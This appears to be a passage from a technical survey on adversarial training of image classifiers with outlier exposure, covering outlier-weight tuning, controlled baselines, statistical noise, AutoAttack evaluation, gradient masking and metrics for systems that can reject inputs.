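*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) uses a text-guided image generator to turn training images into outliers that resemble the ordinary classes. It then trains a network adversarially to separate these outliers from ordinary images, and evaluates it by AUROC, not by its accuracy on the ordinary classes. In the paper's experiments, replacing the usual training outliers of ALOE and ATD with house numbers, handwritten digits or noise made both methods worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

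They use Gaussian distributions to explain why similar outliers help. In one dimension, suppose that familiar inputs have mean 0, test outliers have mean 4, both have variance 1, and an attacker can move any input by 0.5. If the training outliers also have mean 4, the learned boundary is at 2, and 6.7% of each group is on the wrong side after the attack. If the training outliers have mean 6, the boundary moves to 3. The detector then wrongly rejects only 0.6% of familiar inputs but misses 31% of the outliers, for an average error of 15.7%. Raising the outlier weight is therefore a poor substitute for better outliers, particularly if a large weight also reduces accuracy.

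### One binary classifier per class

Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, studied a related design that has no outside images. It trains a separate network $D_k$ for each CIFAR-10 class to distinguish that class from the other nine, which play the part of outliers. With attacks on both groups, each network maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{class } k}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon_1}\log D_k(x+\delta)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x' \notin \text{class } k}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon_2}\log\big(1-D_k(x'+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

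When an image's class is unknown, the system chooses the class with the highest of the ten outputs before the final sigmoid. An attacker must therefore lower the correct class's output below another or raise another above it.

On the network for one class, Yin found that attacking both groups, rather than only the "outliers", raised AUROC on attacked images but lowered it on clean ones. The complete ten-class system showed a similar tradeoff when compared with an ordinary robust classifier. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, its robust accuracy was higher (72.3% compared with 70.2%), but its clean accuracy was lower (88.1% compared with 90.8%). Its lead in robust accuracy grew under larger attacks.

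The two systems also differ in architecture and training radius, so the ten-class result does not isolate the effect of the attacks. Neither result shows the effect of adding photographs from outside the ten classes, and Yin left open whether they would improve classification in this design. The experiments show that a detector can become more robust while its clean performance falls, so the choice of weight should take both into account.

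### Choosing the weight on validation data

No published value of $\eta$ or $\lambda$ is a safe default, because its effect depends on the loss, the outliers and the network. A practical rule is to choose the weight with the best detection among those that keep the loss of accuracy within fixed limits. If $A$ is clean accuracy, $R$ is robust accuracy and $D$ is the detection score, the rule is

$$\max_\eta D(\eta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(\eta) \ge A(0)-t_A, \quad R(\eta) \ge R(0)-t_R.$$

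The limits $t_A$ and $t_R$ are the largest acceptable losses. One can apply the rule as follows:

1. **Separate the data.** Hold out some labelled training images, and take the training, validation and test outliers from different sources. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained ATD with food photographs, used house numbers for validation and tested on eight other datasets. House numbers are easy to tell from CIFAR-10, so it is better to add a validation set that looks more like the ordinary classes. In the tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, plain outlier exposure scored 99.97% on TinyImageNet, which comes from the same source as its training outliers, but only 90.6% on CIFAR-100.

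2. **Fix the limits and the detection score before training.** Different scores can favour different settings. When ATOM selects training outliers for CIFAR-10, it can skip a fraction of those that look most familiar. Under attack, skipping an eighth gave the lowest false positive rate (20.6%, compared with 22.4% for skipping half). But AUROC was higher for skipping half, at 95.2% compared with 88.9%. If attacks on the detector are a realistic threat, the chosen score should include them.

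3. **Train with several weights.** A reasonable first set for HALO is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, with the data, β and the number of labelled images per step unchanged. The small values matter because accuracy may peak below the default of 2. Attack the outliers during training, since clean outliers lowered robust accuracy in all three ALOE comparisons.

4. **Choose every checkpoint in the same way.** Use robust accuracy on the held-out labelled images. Choosing one model by accuracy and another by AUROC would mix the effect of the weight with the effect of the selection rule.

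5. **Screen the weights with a cheaper attack, then use AutoAttack on the best few.** With 2,000 images and an accuracy near 47%, the standard error is about 1.1 points. Testing every model on the same images reduces the error in the differences, but a limit of half a point still requires a larger sample.

6. **Repeat the promising settings and $\eta = 0$.** In the CIFAR-10 ablation, robust accuracy typically had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points between runs. With three runs per setting, differences below about 0.7 points are hard to distinguish from noise. A HALO run on CIFAR-10 took about 75 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, so three runs at each of six weights would take less than a day.

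7. **Apply the rule, then adjust β.** If two weights detect outliers about equally well, take the smaller one. Try a few values of β at the chosen weight and at $\eta = 0$, because the best value may differ.

Whether to add outliers can depend on how much loss of robust accuracy is acceptable. In the CIFAR-10 ablation, adding them lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points for TRADES and 0.1 points for HAT. A limit of half a point would rule them out for TRADES but allow them for HAT, while a limit of one point would allow them for both.

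If no positive weight meets the limits, a separate detector such as ATD is one alternative. Using training outliers that are closer to the ordinary classes may also improve detection at a smaller weight, provided that the outliers don't include examples of those classes.

After choosing the weight, one must also set the threshold score at which the system rejects an input. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so a detector with a good AUROC can still have a high error rate at the threshold in use. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, HALO had an AUROC of 83.4% on clean images, but its false positive rate was 57% at a true positive rate of 95%. The threshold should be set on the validation data and set again whenever the weight changes, because a larger weight also changes the model's confidence on ordinary images. None of these choices should use the test images or test outliers.

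## Building a baseline that isolates the outlier term

Setting the outlier weight to zero gives an obvious baseline, but removing the outliers often changes more than the loss. The network may also see fewer images, use less compute and reach its best accuracy at a different point in training. Any of these side effects can move robust accuracy by the one or two points that many outlier studies report, so each needs its own control:

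| What changes | Why it matters | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Total images seen | Extra images may delay overfitting | Add the same number of images with a different target |
| Compute | The baseline could have used the same budget | Give both arms equal compute |
| Labelled images per step | Fewer images make the classification gradient noisier | Match the number in both arms |
| Regularisation | Outliers may do the work of a missing regulariser | Tune weight decay and label smoothing in both arms |
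| Best stopping point | Outliers may move the peak later | Save checkpoints throughout and use one selection rule |
| Batch statistics | Outliers change how the network normalises its features | Keep the outliers in the batch but give their loss zero weight |

The last row concerns batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its mean and variance over the current batch. If outliers share a batch with labelled images, they alter the features of those images even when the outlier loss has zero weight. The network also keeps running averages of these statistics and uses them at test time, so the outliers can still affect its predictions after training.

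While attacks are being generated, a network can normalise with the current batch's statistics or with running averages. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the two on CIFAR-10 in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. For a wide 34-layer network, switching to running averages raised clean accuracy from 86.1% to 87.4% and lowered robust accuracy from 52.2% to 51.9%. Most of the changes in clean accuracy from OAT and RATIO are no larger than this 1.3-point gain, so both arms should use the same normalisation mode.

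### Two ways to build the batch

OAT keeps the total batch at 128 images by replacing half of the labelled images with outliers. Lee and colleagues chose this design for fairness, and it equalises compute and total images, but having fewer labelled images probably puts the outlier arm at a disadvantage. When Pang and colleagues cut the batch from 128 to 64 labelled images, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 56.6% to 54.7%, or to 54.9% when they also halved the learning rate. They held the number of epochs fixed, whereas OAT holds the number of steps fixed, so the drop in accuracy could differ in OAT.

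The smaller labelled batch can also favour the outlier arm. Over the same number of steps, the network trains on each labelled image half as often and has less opportunity to memorise it. If the comparison uses the final checkpoint, some of the apparent gain may come from repeating the labelled images less often.

A third run, trained on 64 labelled images and no outliers per step for the same number of steps, would separate these effects. Comparing it with OAT would show what the outliers add, and comparing OAT with the run that uses all 128 labelled images per step would show whether replacing labelled images with outliers is worthwhile.

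OAT halves the labelled loss, so setting only the outlier weight to zero in this third run leaves that loss at half strength. Weight decay, which shrinks every network weight slightly at each step, stays at full strength and so doubles relative to the loss. The control should restore the labelled loss to full weight, or the experimenter should run it at both half and full weight.

HALO instead keeps 128 labelled images in both arms and adds 128 outliers to one, as RATIO does on the CIFAR datasets. This avoids displacing labelled images but gives the outlier arm more compute and more images in total. In HALO, ten attack steps and one weight update take about 11 passes per image. The compute used on outliers would let the baseline train for 100 epochs instead of 50, or use 21-step attacks on the labelled images. RATIO's longer attacks on outliers make the imbalance larger. A fair baseline should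 use the extra compute for whichever option does best on validation data.

Doubling the labelled batch to 256 also equalises compute, but the comparison is fair only if the learning rate suits the larger batch. For the wide network of Pang and colleagues, doubling the batch lowered accuracy under the ten-step attack by 3.7 points at the original learning rate and by 0.5 points when they also doubled the rate. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), however, reports that without extra data, a batch of 512 gave 0.88 points more robust accuracy than a batch of 128. With additional unlabelled images, the largest batch tested, 1,024, was best. The best batch size can therefore differ between the two arms.

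Both designs are valid. The fixed-total design suits someone with a limited compute budget, while the fixed-labelled design suits someone who wants to know whether outliers help when labelled training stays the same.

### A baseline with enough regularisation

Weight decay deserves the most attention. Pang and colleagues surveyed more than twenty adversarial training recipes for CIFAR-10 and found values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005, even among studies that used the same architecture. In their own tests, a slightly different value could reduce robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Smaller values made the network learn faster but overfit more.

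This matters for OAT because Lee and colleagues used 0.0002 for their PGD-trained networks. Pang and colleagues trained the same wide 34-layer architecture with 0.0005 and no outliers:

| CIFAR-10, PGD training | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, no outliers | 0.0002 | 87.5% | 48.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, with outliers | 0.0002 | 86.6% | 50.0% |
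| Pang and colleagues, no outliers | 0.0005 | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The better recipe raised robust accuracy by 3.9 points, more than twice the gain from outliers. The recipes also differ in learning-rate schedule and other details, so weight decay may not explain the whole gap. Still, outliers may have helped partly because the baseline had too little regularisation. Lee and colleagues' result counts against this explanation, because adding outliers to robust self-training still raised robust accuracy under the original recipe, which has a weight decay of 0.0005. RATIO and its baseline also used a weight decay of 0.0005.

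Label smoothing is a particularly informative control because it uses the same uniform label. With smoothing strength $s$, the target for a truck image is $1-s+s/K$ for "truck" and $s/K$ for every other class. With ten classes and $s = 0.2$, that is 0.82 and 0.02. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$(1-s)\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + s\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x),u).$$

The second part is the outlier loss applied to the labelled images, which amounts to label smoothing. If smoothing gives the same gain as an outlier term, softer predictions may explain the gain and the extra images may be unnecessary. Pang and colleagues found that smoothing of 0.2 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.2% to 53.0% on the wide network, and 0.3 raised it from 48.5% to 49.2% on a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy barely changed. The 0.8-point gain on the wide network is nearly half of OAT's 1.7-point gain and required no extra images.

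Label smoothing and weight decay seem to matter less when the training recipe is already strong. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) starts from networks with strong pre-training and augmentation. Raising label smoothing from 0.1 to 0.2 improved robust accuracy by 0.2 points for a vision transformer and lowered it by 0.2 points for a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Neither a larger nor a smaller weight decay helped. A short search over both settings is therefore enough to show whether a given baseline is sensitive to them.

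### Control runs and which ones exist

The most useful controls change one property of the extra images at a time:

| Control run | What it tests | Published results on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same outliers, zero weight | Batch statistics | None for OAT, RATIO or HALO |
| Same outliers, no attack on them | The value of attacking outliers | Chen and colleagues, at radius 1/255 |
| Label smoothing | Softer targets without extra images | Pang and colleagues, with no outlier arm |
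| CutMix | Another regulariser | Lee and colleagues |
| Noise images with uniform labels | Whether photographic content matters | None for OAT, RATIO or HALO |
| Pseudo-labelled images | Whether class labels use extra images better | Lee and Lee; Lee and colleagues |

The zero-weight run should send the outliers through the network exactly as the full method does. If the code processes outliers and labelled images in separate batches, each with its own statistics, the outliers don't affect the labelled images' features during training, but they can still shift the running averages that the network uses at test time. If the code also keeps the outliers out of those averages, the zero-weight run is the same as the ordinary baseline and is unnecessary.

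The most important missing run at ordinary radii is one that trains on unattacked outliers. Such outliers lowered robust accuracy in all three of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, but those comparisons used a radius of 1/255, which is too small to settle what happens at 8/255.

Noise images would test the shared-feature explanation because they can match the outliers in number, target and attack but contain no natural textures or objects. Shuffling the pixels of training images gives a closer match than random colours because it preserves each image's colour distribution. If noise helps as much as photographs, shared photographic features are probably not the reason. If noise helps less, the result is harder to interpret, because a network can quickly learn to recognise noise, after which the outlier loss has almost no gradient. Logging that loss in both runs would show whether this happened.

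Regularisers should be tested both alone and combined with outliers. Lee and colleagues did this in training without attacks, using Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 5.5% with neither method, 4.8% with outliers, 4.1% with Mixup and 3.9% with both. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding rates were 25.1%, 24.4%, 22.6% and 21.6%. Mixup alone reduced error more than outliers alone, but adding outliers to Mixup reduced it further. In adversarial training, they compared outliers with CutMix but did not combine them, so their results don't show whether the two gains add up.

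Comparisons with pseudo-labelled images also need careful matching, because either kind of label can do harm when applied to the wrong images. To test fairly which source of extra images is more useful, the pseudo-label arm should use images of the ordinary classes and the other arm should use true outliers, with equal numbers of images and the same attacks and batch sizes. To test the labels alone, both arms must use identical images, as in Lee and Lee's experiment with the ImageNet images closest to CIFAR-10.

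### Comparing curves instead of single points

Even a well-controlled pair of networks can mislead if their clean accuracies differ. Augustin and colleagues trained two CIFAR-100 networks without outliers, which give two possible baselines for the same RATIO network:

| CIFAR-100, tested at ℓ2 0.5 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, training radius 0.5 | 70.60% | 43.23% |
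| No outliers, training radius 0.25 | 75.84% | 37.26% |
| RATIO, training radius 0.25 | 74.38% | 42.41% |

Against the baseline with radius 0.25, RATIO gains 5.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.5 points of clean accuracy. Against the baseline with radius 0.5, it loses 0.8 points of robust accuracy and gains 3.8 points of clean accuracy. A straight line between the two baselines gives a fairer comparison at RATIO's own clean accuracy:

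$$43.23 + \frac{74.38-70.60}{75.84-70.60}\,(37.26-43.23) \approx 38.9.$$

RATIO's 42.4% is 3.5 points above this line, so a change in training radius is unlikely to account for all of its gain.

The main weakness of this estimate is that it assumes a linear trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Trade-off curves often bulge above a straight line, which would make the true baseline higher than 38.9%. In Zhang and colleagues' TRADES results on CIFAR-10, a line between β = 1 and β = 5 predicts 46.7% robust accuracy at the clean accuracy of β = 2, but the measured value was 48.2%. The same 1.5-point gap on CIFAR-100 would reduce RATIO's advantage from 3.5 points to 2.

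Changing the training radius may also be a poor way to trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. TRADES, label smoothing or a mixture of clean and attacked images might give a better trade-off curve without outliers. All six accuracies are also noisy. If each has an independent standard error of 0.7 points (0.5 from the test sample and 0.5 from the training run), the 3.5-point advantage has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

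A new study should train four or five settings in each arm, for example with several values of β or several in-distribution radii. Both arms should cover the same range of clean accuracy so that the comparison doesn't require extrapolation. The outlier term improves the trade-off if its curve of robust accuracy against clean accuracy lies above the baseline's. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much clean accuracy the application needs.

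Both arms also need the same number of tuning trials. Suppose six outlier weights are equally good, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best of six runs will score about 0.5 points above the average by luck alone. Comparing it with a single baseline run would show a gain of about half a point even if the outlier term had no effect. Retraining the chosen setting with new random seeds removes this advantage.

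### How large a difference has to be

One of the two kinds of noise that affect every comparison is sampling noise, which comes from the limited number of test images. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ images, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, or 0.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy with 10,000 images. If two networks had separate test sets of this size, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of 0.7 points.

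Testing both networks on the same images reduces the standard error of the difference in robust accuracy, because only the images on which they disagree affect that difference. If, out of $n$ images, only the first network classifies $b$ correctly under attack and only the second classifies $c$ correctly, the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. With 1,000 disagreements among 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.3 points. Saving the result for each image makes this calculation possible, but papers rarely publish those results.

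Noise between runs comes from random starting weights, image order and random choices in the attacks. A larger test set doesn't remove it. In the ablations by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was 0.3 to 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 to 0.88 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 range is wider partly because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

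Their largest CIFAR-10 difference from adding outliers was a loss of 0.9 points with TRADES. Based on the spread between runs, the standard error of this difference is about 0.33 points, so the loss is 2.6 standard errors. With only three runs in each arm, this is suggestive but not conclusive. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.4 points, detecting a true difference of half a point with 80% probability takes about ten runs per arm, and detecting a difference of one point takes three or four.

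The Restricted ImageNet results of Augustin and colleagues have much more sampling noise than they appear to, because the attacks almost certainly covered only 512 images. All 18 non-zero robust accuracies match multiples of 1/512. An arbitrary percentage with two decimal places has only about a 5% chance of matching one, and the clean accuracies don't match.

At the larger training radius, RATIO's gain was eight images, from 244 to 252. With 512 images, the standard error is 2.2 points for each accuracy and 3.1 points for the difference, if the errors are independent. The 1.6-point gain is about half of that. Testing both networks on the same images could make the result clearer, but only if the networks disagreed on very few images. For example, 10 images gained and 2 lost would be fairly strong evidence, whereas 28 gained and 20 lost would be weak. The paper does not report these counts.

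The gain at the smaller training radius is more convincing. The count rose from 188 images to 220, or 6.3 points, which is about twice the standard error for independent samples.

### Choosing checkpoints in both arms

Because of robust overfitting, a difference in stopping time can look like an effect of outliers. When Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without outliers at an ℓ2 radius of 128/255, robust accuracy fell by 2.7 points after its peak. RATIO's gain at almost the same radius was 2.9 points. A comparison of final checkpoints could show a gain of about that size even if outliers did nothing except prevent overfitting. Augustin and colleagues stopped early, so robust overfitting does not explain RATIO's gain.

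The drop in robust accuracy from its best point in training to the end varies widely between settings. On SVHN, the drop was 6.6 points with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 but only 1.2 with an ℓ2 radius of 128/255. On ImageNet, it was 22.8 points with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. TRADES needs the same care, because when Rice and colleagues reproduced it on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best to 49.4% at the end.

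Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set, as Augustin and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did, can raise the score of one arm more than the other. RATIO was most robust at the end of training, so it may have many checkpoints near its peak, while ordinary adversarial training peaks briefly after a drop in the learning rate. Suppose scores near the peak have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best of twenty such checkpoints would score about 0.75 points above their average, but the best of three only about 0.35. This selection would favour RATIO, the arm with the outlier term, by about 0.4 points.

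Choosing checkpoints on held-out labelled images keeps the test images out of the choice. Lyons Keenan and colleagues selected every model with the same ten-step attack on validation data. With 1,000 validation images, an accuracy estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a larger set is better. Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints also makes the choice less sensitive to an epoch that scores well by chance.

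The training schedule can also bias the comparison. Lee and colleagues found that, in training without attacks, the network with outliers learned more slowly at first but finished with higher accuracy. A short schedule could stop such a network too early, while a long one could overfit the baseline. Plotting robust accuracy on the validation images throughout training shows whether each arm has peaked. If one arm is still improving at the end, both need a longer run.

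### What to report

A reader can judge the effect of an outlier term if the report includes:

- **Batches:** the number of labelled images and outliers per step, whether they share batch statistics, and how the code scales each loss.
- **Budget:** total steps, how often the network sees each labelled image, attack steps on each side, and training time on the same hardware.
- **Baseline tuning:** weight decay, label smoothing, learning-rate schedule and augmentation for both arms, with the number of settings tried in each.
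- **Controls:** results with zero outlier weight, with unattacked outliers, and with at least one regulariser that needs no extra images.
- **Trade-off:** clean and robust accuracy for every setting trained, including those that did worse than the baseline.
- **Checkpoints:** the selection rule, the size of the validation set, and robust accuracy at both the selected and final checkpoints.
- **Noise:** the number of attacked test images, the number of training runs and the result of each run, and how many images each network alone classified correctly under attack.

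## Testing robust accuracy with attacks

Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if the attack misses more adversarial examples on one network than on the other. Most of OAT's apparent gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from images that a better attack could still break. Adding outliers to PGD training raised accuracy by 6.9 points under a 100-step PGD attack, but by only 1.7 points under AutoAttack.

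### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to two features of ordinary PGD: its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody has to tune them for each model:

- **APGD-CE** maximises the cross-entropy for 100 iterations and adjusts its own step size.
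- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same step rule with a different loss. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of those nine classes, and succeeds if one lies within the radius.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

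Both APGD attacks begin with a step size of twice the radius. In a 100-step run, they check their progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, and then more often. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the attack has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

The loss matters more than the step rule. With correct class $y$ and logits sorted as $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge \dots$, two alternatives to cross-entropy are

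$$\mathrm{CW} = \max_{i\ne y} z_i - z_y, \qquad \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The CW loss, from the Carlini–Wagner attack, is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) has the same property, but does not depend on the scale of the logits. If a truck image has logits of 5 for "truck", 3 for "automobile" and 1 for "ship", the CW loss is −2 and the DLR is −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes the CW loss to −20 but leaves the DLR at −0.5. Across the ℓ∞ models that Croce and Hein tested, switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy from 54.0% to 48.5%. Replacing the best fixed-step PGD with APGD while keeping cross-entropy lowered it by only 0.8 points.

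AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, because one success proves that a harmful perturbation exists. Different attacks break different images. On one defence with 79.3% clean accuracy, FAB found no adversarial examples. APGD-CE left 40.0% of images correctly classified, targeted APGD-DLR left 32.3% and Square Attack left 20.4%, but only 18.5% were still classified correctly under all four.

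*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that the attacks run in sequence, each only on the images the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. This saves compute, but the log shows only what each attack added, not how strong it would be alone.

### What AutoAttack can miss

AutoAttack remains the standard test on RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Its estimates seem close to the true robust accuracy for ordinary adversarially trained networks. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models in the RobustBench paper, adding another strong attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points.

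AutoAttack is less reliable for some model designs. RobustBench excludes models with zero input gradients, random behaviour or an optimisation loop at test time, because these features can make standard attacks fail even when the model is not robust. Such models need an adaptive attack, which the tester writes with full knowledge of the defence. OAT and RATIO change only the training, so their classifiers meet the RobustBench conditions. A detector that can reject inputs changes the decision rule, and AutoAttack does not target the changed rule.

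The checklist summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls for testing with adaptive attacks and several kinds of attack, and for checking that each attack has converged. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds that no single procedure yet covers all of deterministic, random, multimodal and agent-based systems.

The main danger is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients don't lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist nearby. RobustBench raises a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because Square Attack doesn't use gradients and should rarely find adversarial examples that those attacks missed.

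Masking can occur even in TRADES. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained two CIFAR-100 networks that differed only in their random seed:

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Anyone choosing between these runs by PGD-10 accuracy would pick the one with half the robust accuracy. The same error can occur when choosing checkpoints or outlier weights.

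Small batches, low values of β and high learning rates make masking more likely. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, masking affected all ten runs at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. With β = 6, it affected one run in ten at 128 and none at the larger sizes. If adding an outlier term also means using a smaller labelled batch or a different β, the risk of masking could therefore change in only one arm of the comparison.

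Li and colleagues detect masking with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how much further an attack could raise the loss if the gradient stayed constant. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, for an ℓ∞ attack that ends at $x^k$ it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k-x,\,g\rangle, \qquad g=\nabla_x L(x^k).$$

If the radius is 8 and the attack has raised a pixel with gradient 0.1 by 5, that pixel contributes 8 × 0.1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.3. It would contribute zero if the attack had raised it by the full 8. A high average is a sign that attacks are failing to converge. A vanishing gradient also gives a value near zero, so a low average doesn't prove that the attack is good.

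### How OAT's gain depends on the attack

Lee and colleagues tested their networks with PGD, the CW attack and AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy without and then with outliers for the first two, and the change in points for all three:

| Classes and training | PGD-100 | CW-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 49.9% → 56.8% (+6.9) | 50.8% → 52.4% (+1.6) | +1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.7% → 59.7% (+4.0) | 54.0% → 55.7% (+1.7) | +1.8 |
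| CIFAR-100, PGD | 24.7% → 30.0% (+5.4) | 24.7% → 27.9% (+3.2) | +2.6 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 30.2% → 34.2% (+4.0) | 28.0% → 29.0% (+1.1) | +0.9 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, PGD | 48.8% → 59.0% (+10.3) | 48.9% → 54.7% (+5.8) | +5.5 |

In every row, the gain in robust accuracy under PGD is about two to four times the gain under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, PGD was slightly stronger than the CW attack against the baseline but much weaker against the network trained with outliers.

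Lee and colleagues conclude from the AutoAttack results that OAT's benefit does not rely on masked gradients. That conclusion is reasonable only for the part of the gain that remains under AutoAttack. The problem also arises without outlier training. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that robustness tests are particularly sensitive to attack configuration. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), two training setups looked more robust under PGD and a single-step attack but not under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant.

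Raising the outlier weight makes the disagreement larger. These CIFAR-10 results use 20-step attacks:

| Outlier weight | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 52.7% |
| 2 | 58.3% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 52.0% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 59.5% | 51.2% |

At a weight of 5, the network appears 9.1 points more robust than the baseline under the PGD attack but only 0.1 points more under the CW attack. Someone who tuned the weight with PGD would choose this weight, even though almost none of the CW gain remains.

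### Shared features or flatter predictions

Lee and colleagues say the gap arises because outliers share few of the features that the CW attack exploits. They connect this to a general trade-off in which stronger attacks transfer less well between datasets.

Another possibility is that outliers make predictions flatter, which weakens attacks based on cross-entropy. The gradient of that loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i,$$

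where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. The attack lowers the correct logit and raises each wrong logit in proportion to its probability. Suppose a confident network gives a truck image 0.90 for "truck", 0.09 for "automobile" and 0.01 shared among the other eight classes. "Automobile" then receives 90% of the upward push. If a flatter network gives 0.30 for "truck", 0.10 for "automobile" and 0.075 for each of the others, "automobile" receives only 14%. The attack spends most of its effort on classes that are less likely to overtake "truck". The CW loss pushes only the strongest wrong class in both cases.

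Two results favour this explanation. CutMix uses no outliers, but its mixed labels also discourage confident predictions. It raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 3.5 points under PGD-100, 1.6 under the CW attack and 0.8 under AutoAttack, a pattern similar to OAT's. Croce and Hein tested a RATIO network, which had 74.7% robust accuracy under APGD-CE and 72.9% under targeted APGD-DLR. The gap was 1.8 points, compared with 0.1 to 0.9 for the four other CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. The networks differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

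A direct test would multiply the logits by a constant inside the attack's loss, which changes no prediction. For the flatter network above, a constant of 10 raises the share of the push on "automobile" from 14% to 69%. The test would run PGD with constants such as 1, 3, 10 and 30 on networks trained with and without outliers, and count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every version of the attack. If accuracy falls towards the CW result mainly for the network trained with outliers, flat predictions explain the gap. If the gap remains, the shared-feature explanation becomes more plausible. Very large constants would make the test fail, because the gradient eventually rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found this problem in a network with very large logits, which kept 79.7% accuracy under APGD-CE but 40.2% under AutoAttack.

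Flat predictions can explain why PGD accuracy rises with the outlier weight, but not directly why CW accuracy falls. CW accuracy may fall because OAT also uses cross-entropy attacks on labelled images during training. If flatter predictions weaken those attacks too, the network trains on easier examples. Repeating the weight experiment with a CW loss for the training attack would test this.

### When the system may reject an input

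If a system has an outlier detector, an attack can make the detector reject an ordinary image without causing a misclassification. Accuracy on the $K$ classes does not measure this failure.

Let $\hat y(z)$ be the most probable ordinary class for input $z$ and let $g(z)$ be the detector's outlier score, with rejection above a threshold $\tau$. A score that counts rejections of ordinary inputs as errors is

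$$R_{\text{accept}} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(z)=y_i \text{ and } g(z)\le\tau \text{ for every } z\in T(x_i)\big].$$

Suppose a tester attacks 100 ordinary images and finds:

| Worst result an attack can achieve | Images |
|---|---|
| None: the image keeps its class and the system accepts it | 30 |
| The image keeps its class, but the system rejects it | 20 |
| The class changes, but the system always rejects the wrong answer | 15 |
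| The class changes and the system accepts the wrong answer | 35 |

The first two rows give a robust accuracy of 50% on the $K$ classes, but $R_{\text{accept}}$ is 30%. A score that treats every rejection as harmless would be 65%. If another network had 45 images in the first row and 5 in the second, its $K$-class robust accuracy would still be 50%, but its $R_{\text{accept}}$ would be 45%.

The right score depends on how harmful a rejection is. If an accepted wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of $c$, the average penalty in the table is $0.35 + 0.35c$. A small $c$ might be reasonable if rejected images go to a human reviewer, but an attacker could then overload the reviewers. The lenient score sets $c$ to zero, so a system that rejects everything would get 100%.

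To calculate $R_{\text{accept}}$, the tester has to record both the classification result and the detection result for each image, because separate overall percentages don't determine it. If 50% of images resist classification attacks and 60% resist attacks on the detector, the share that resists both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

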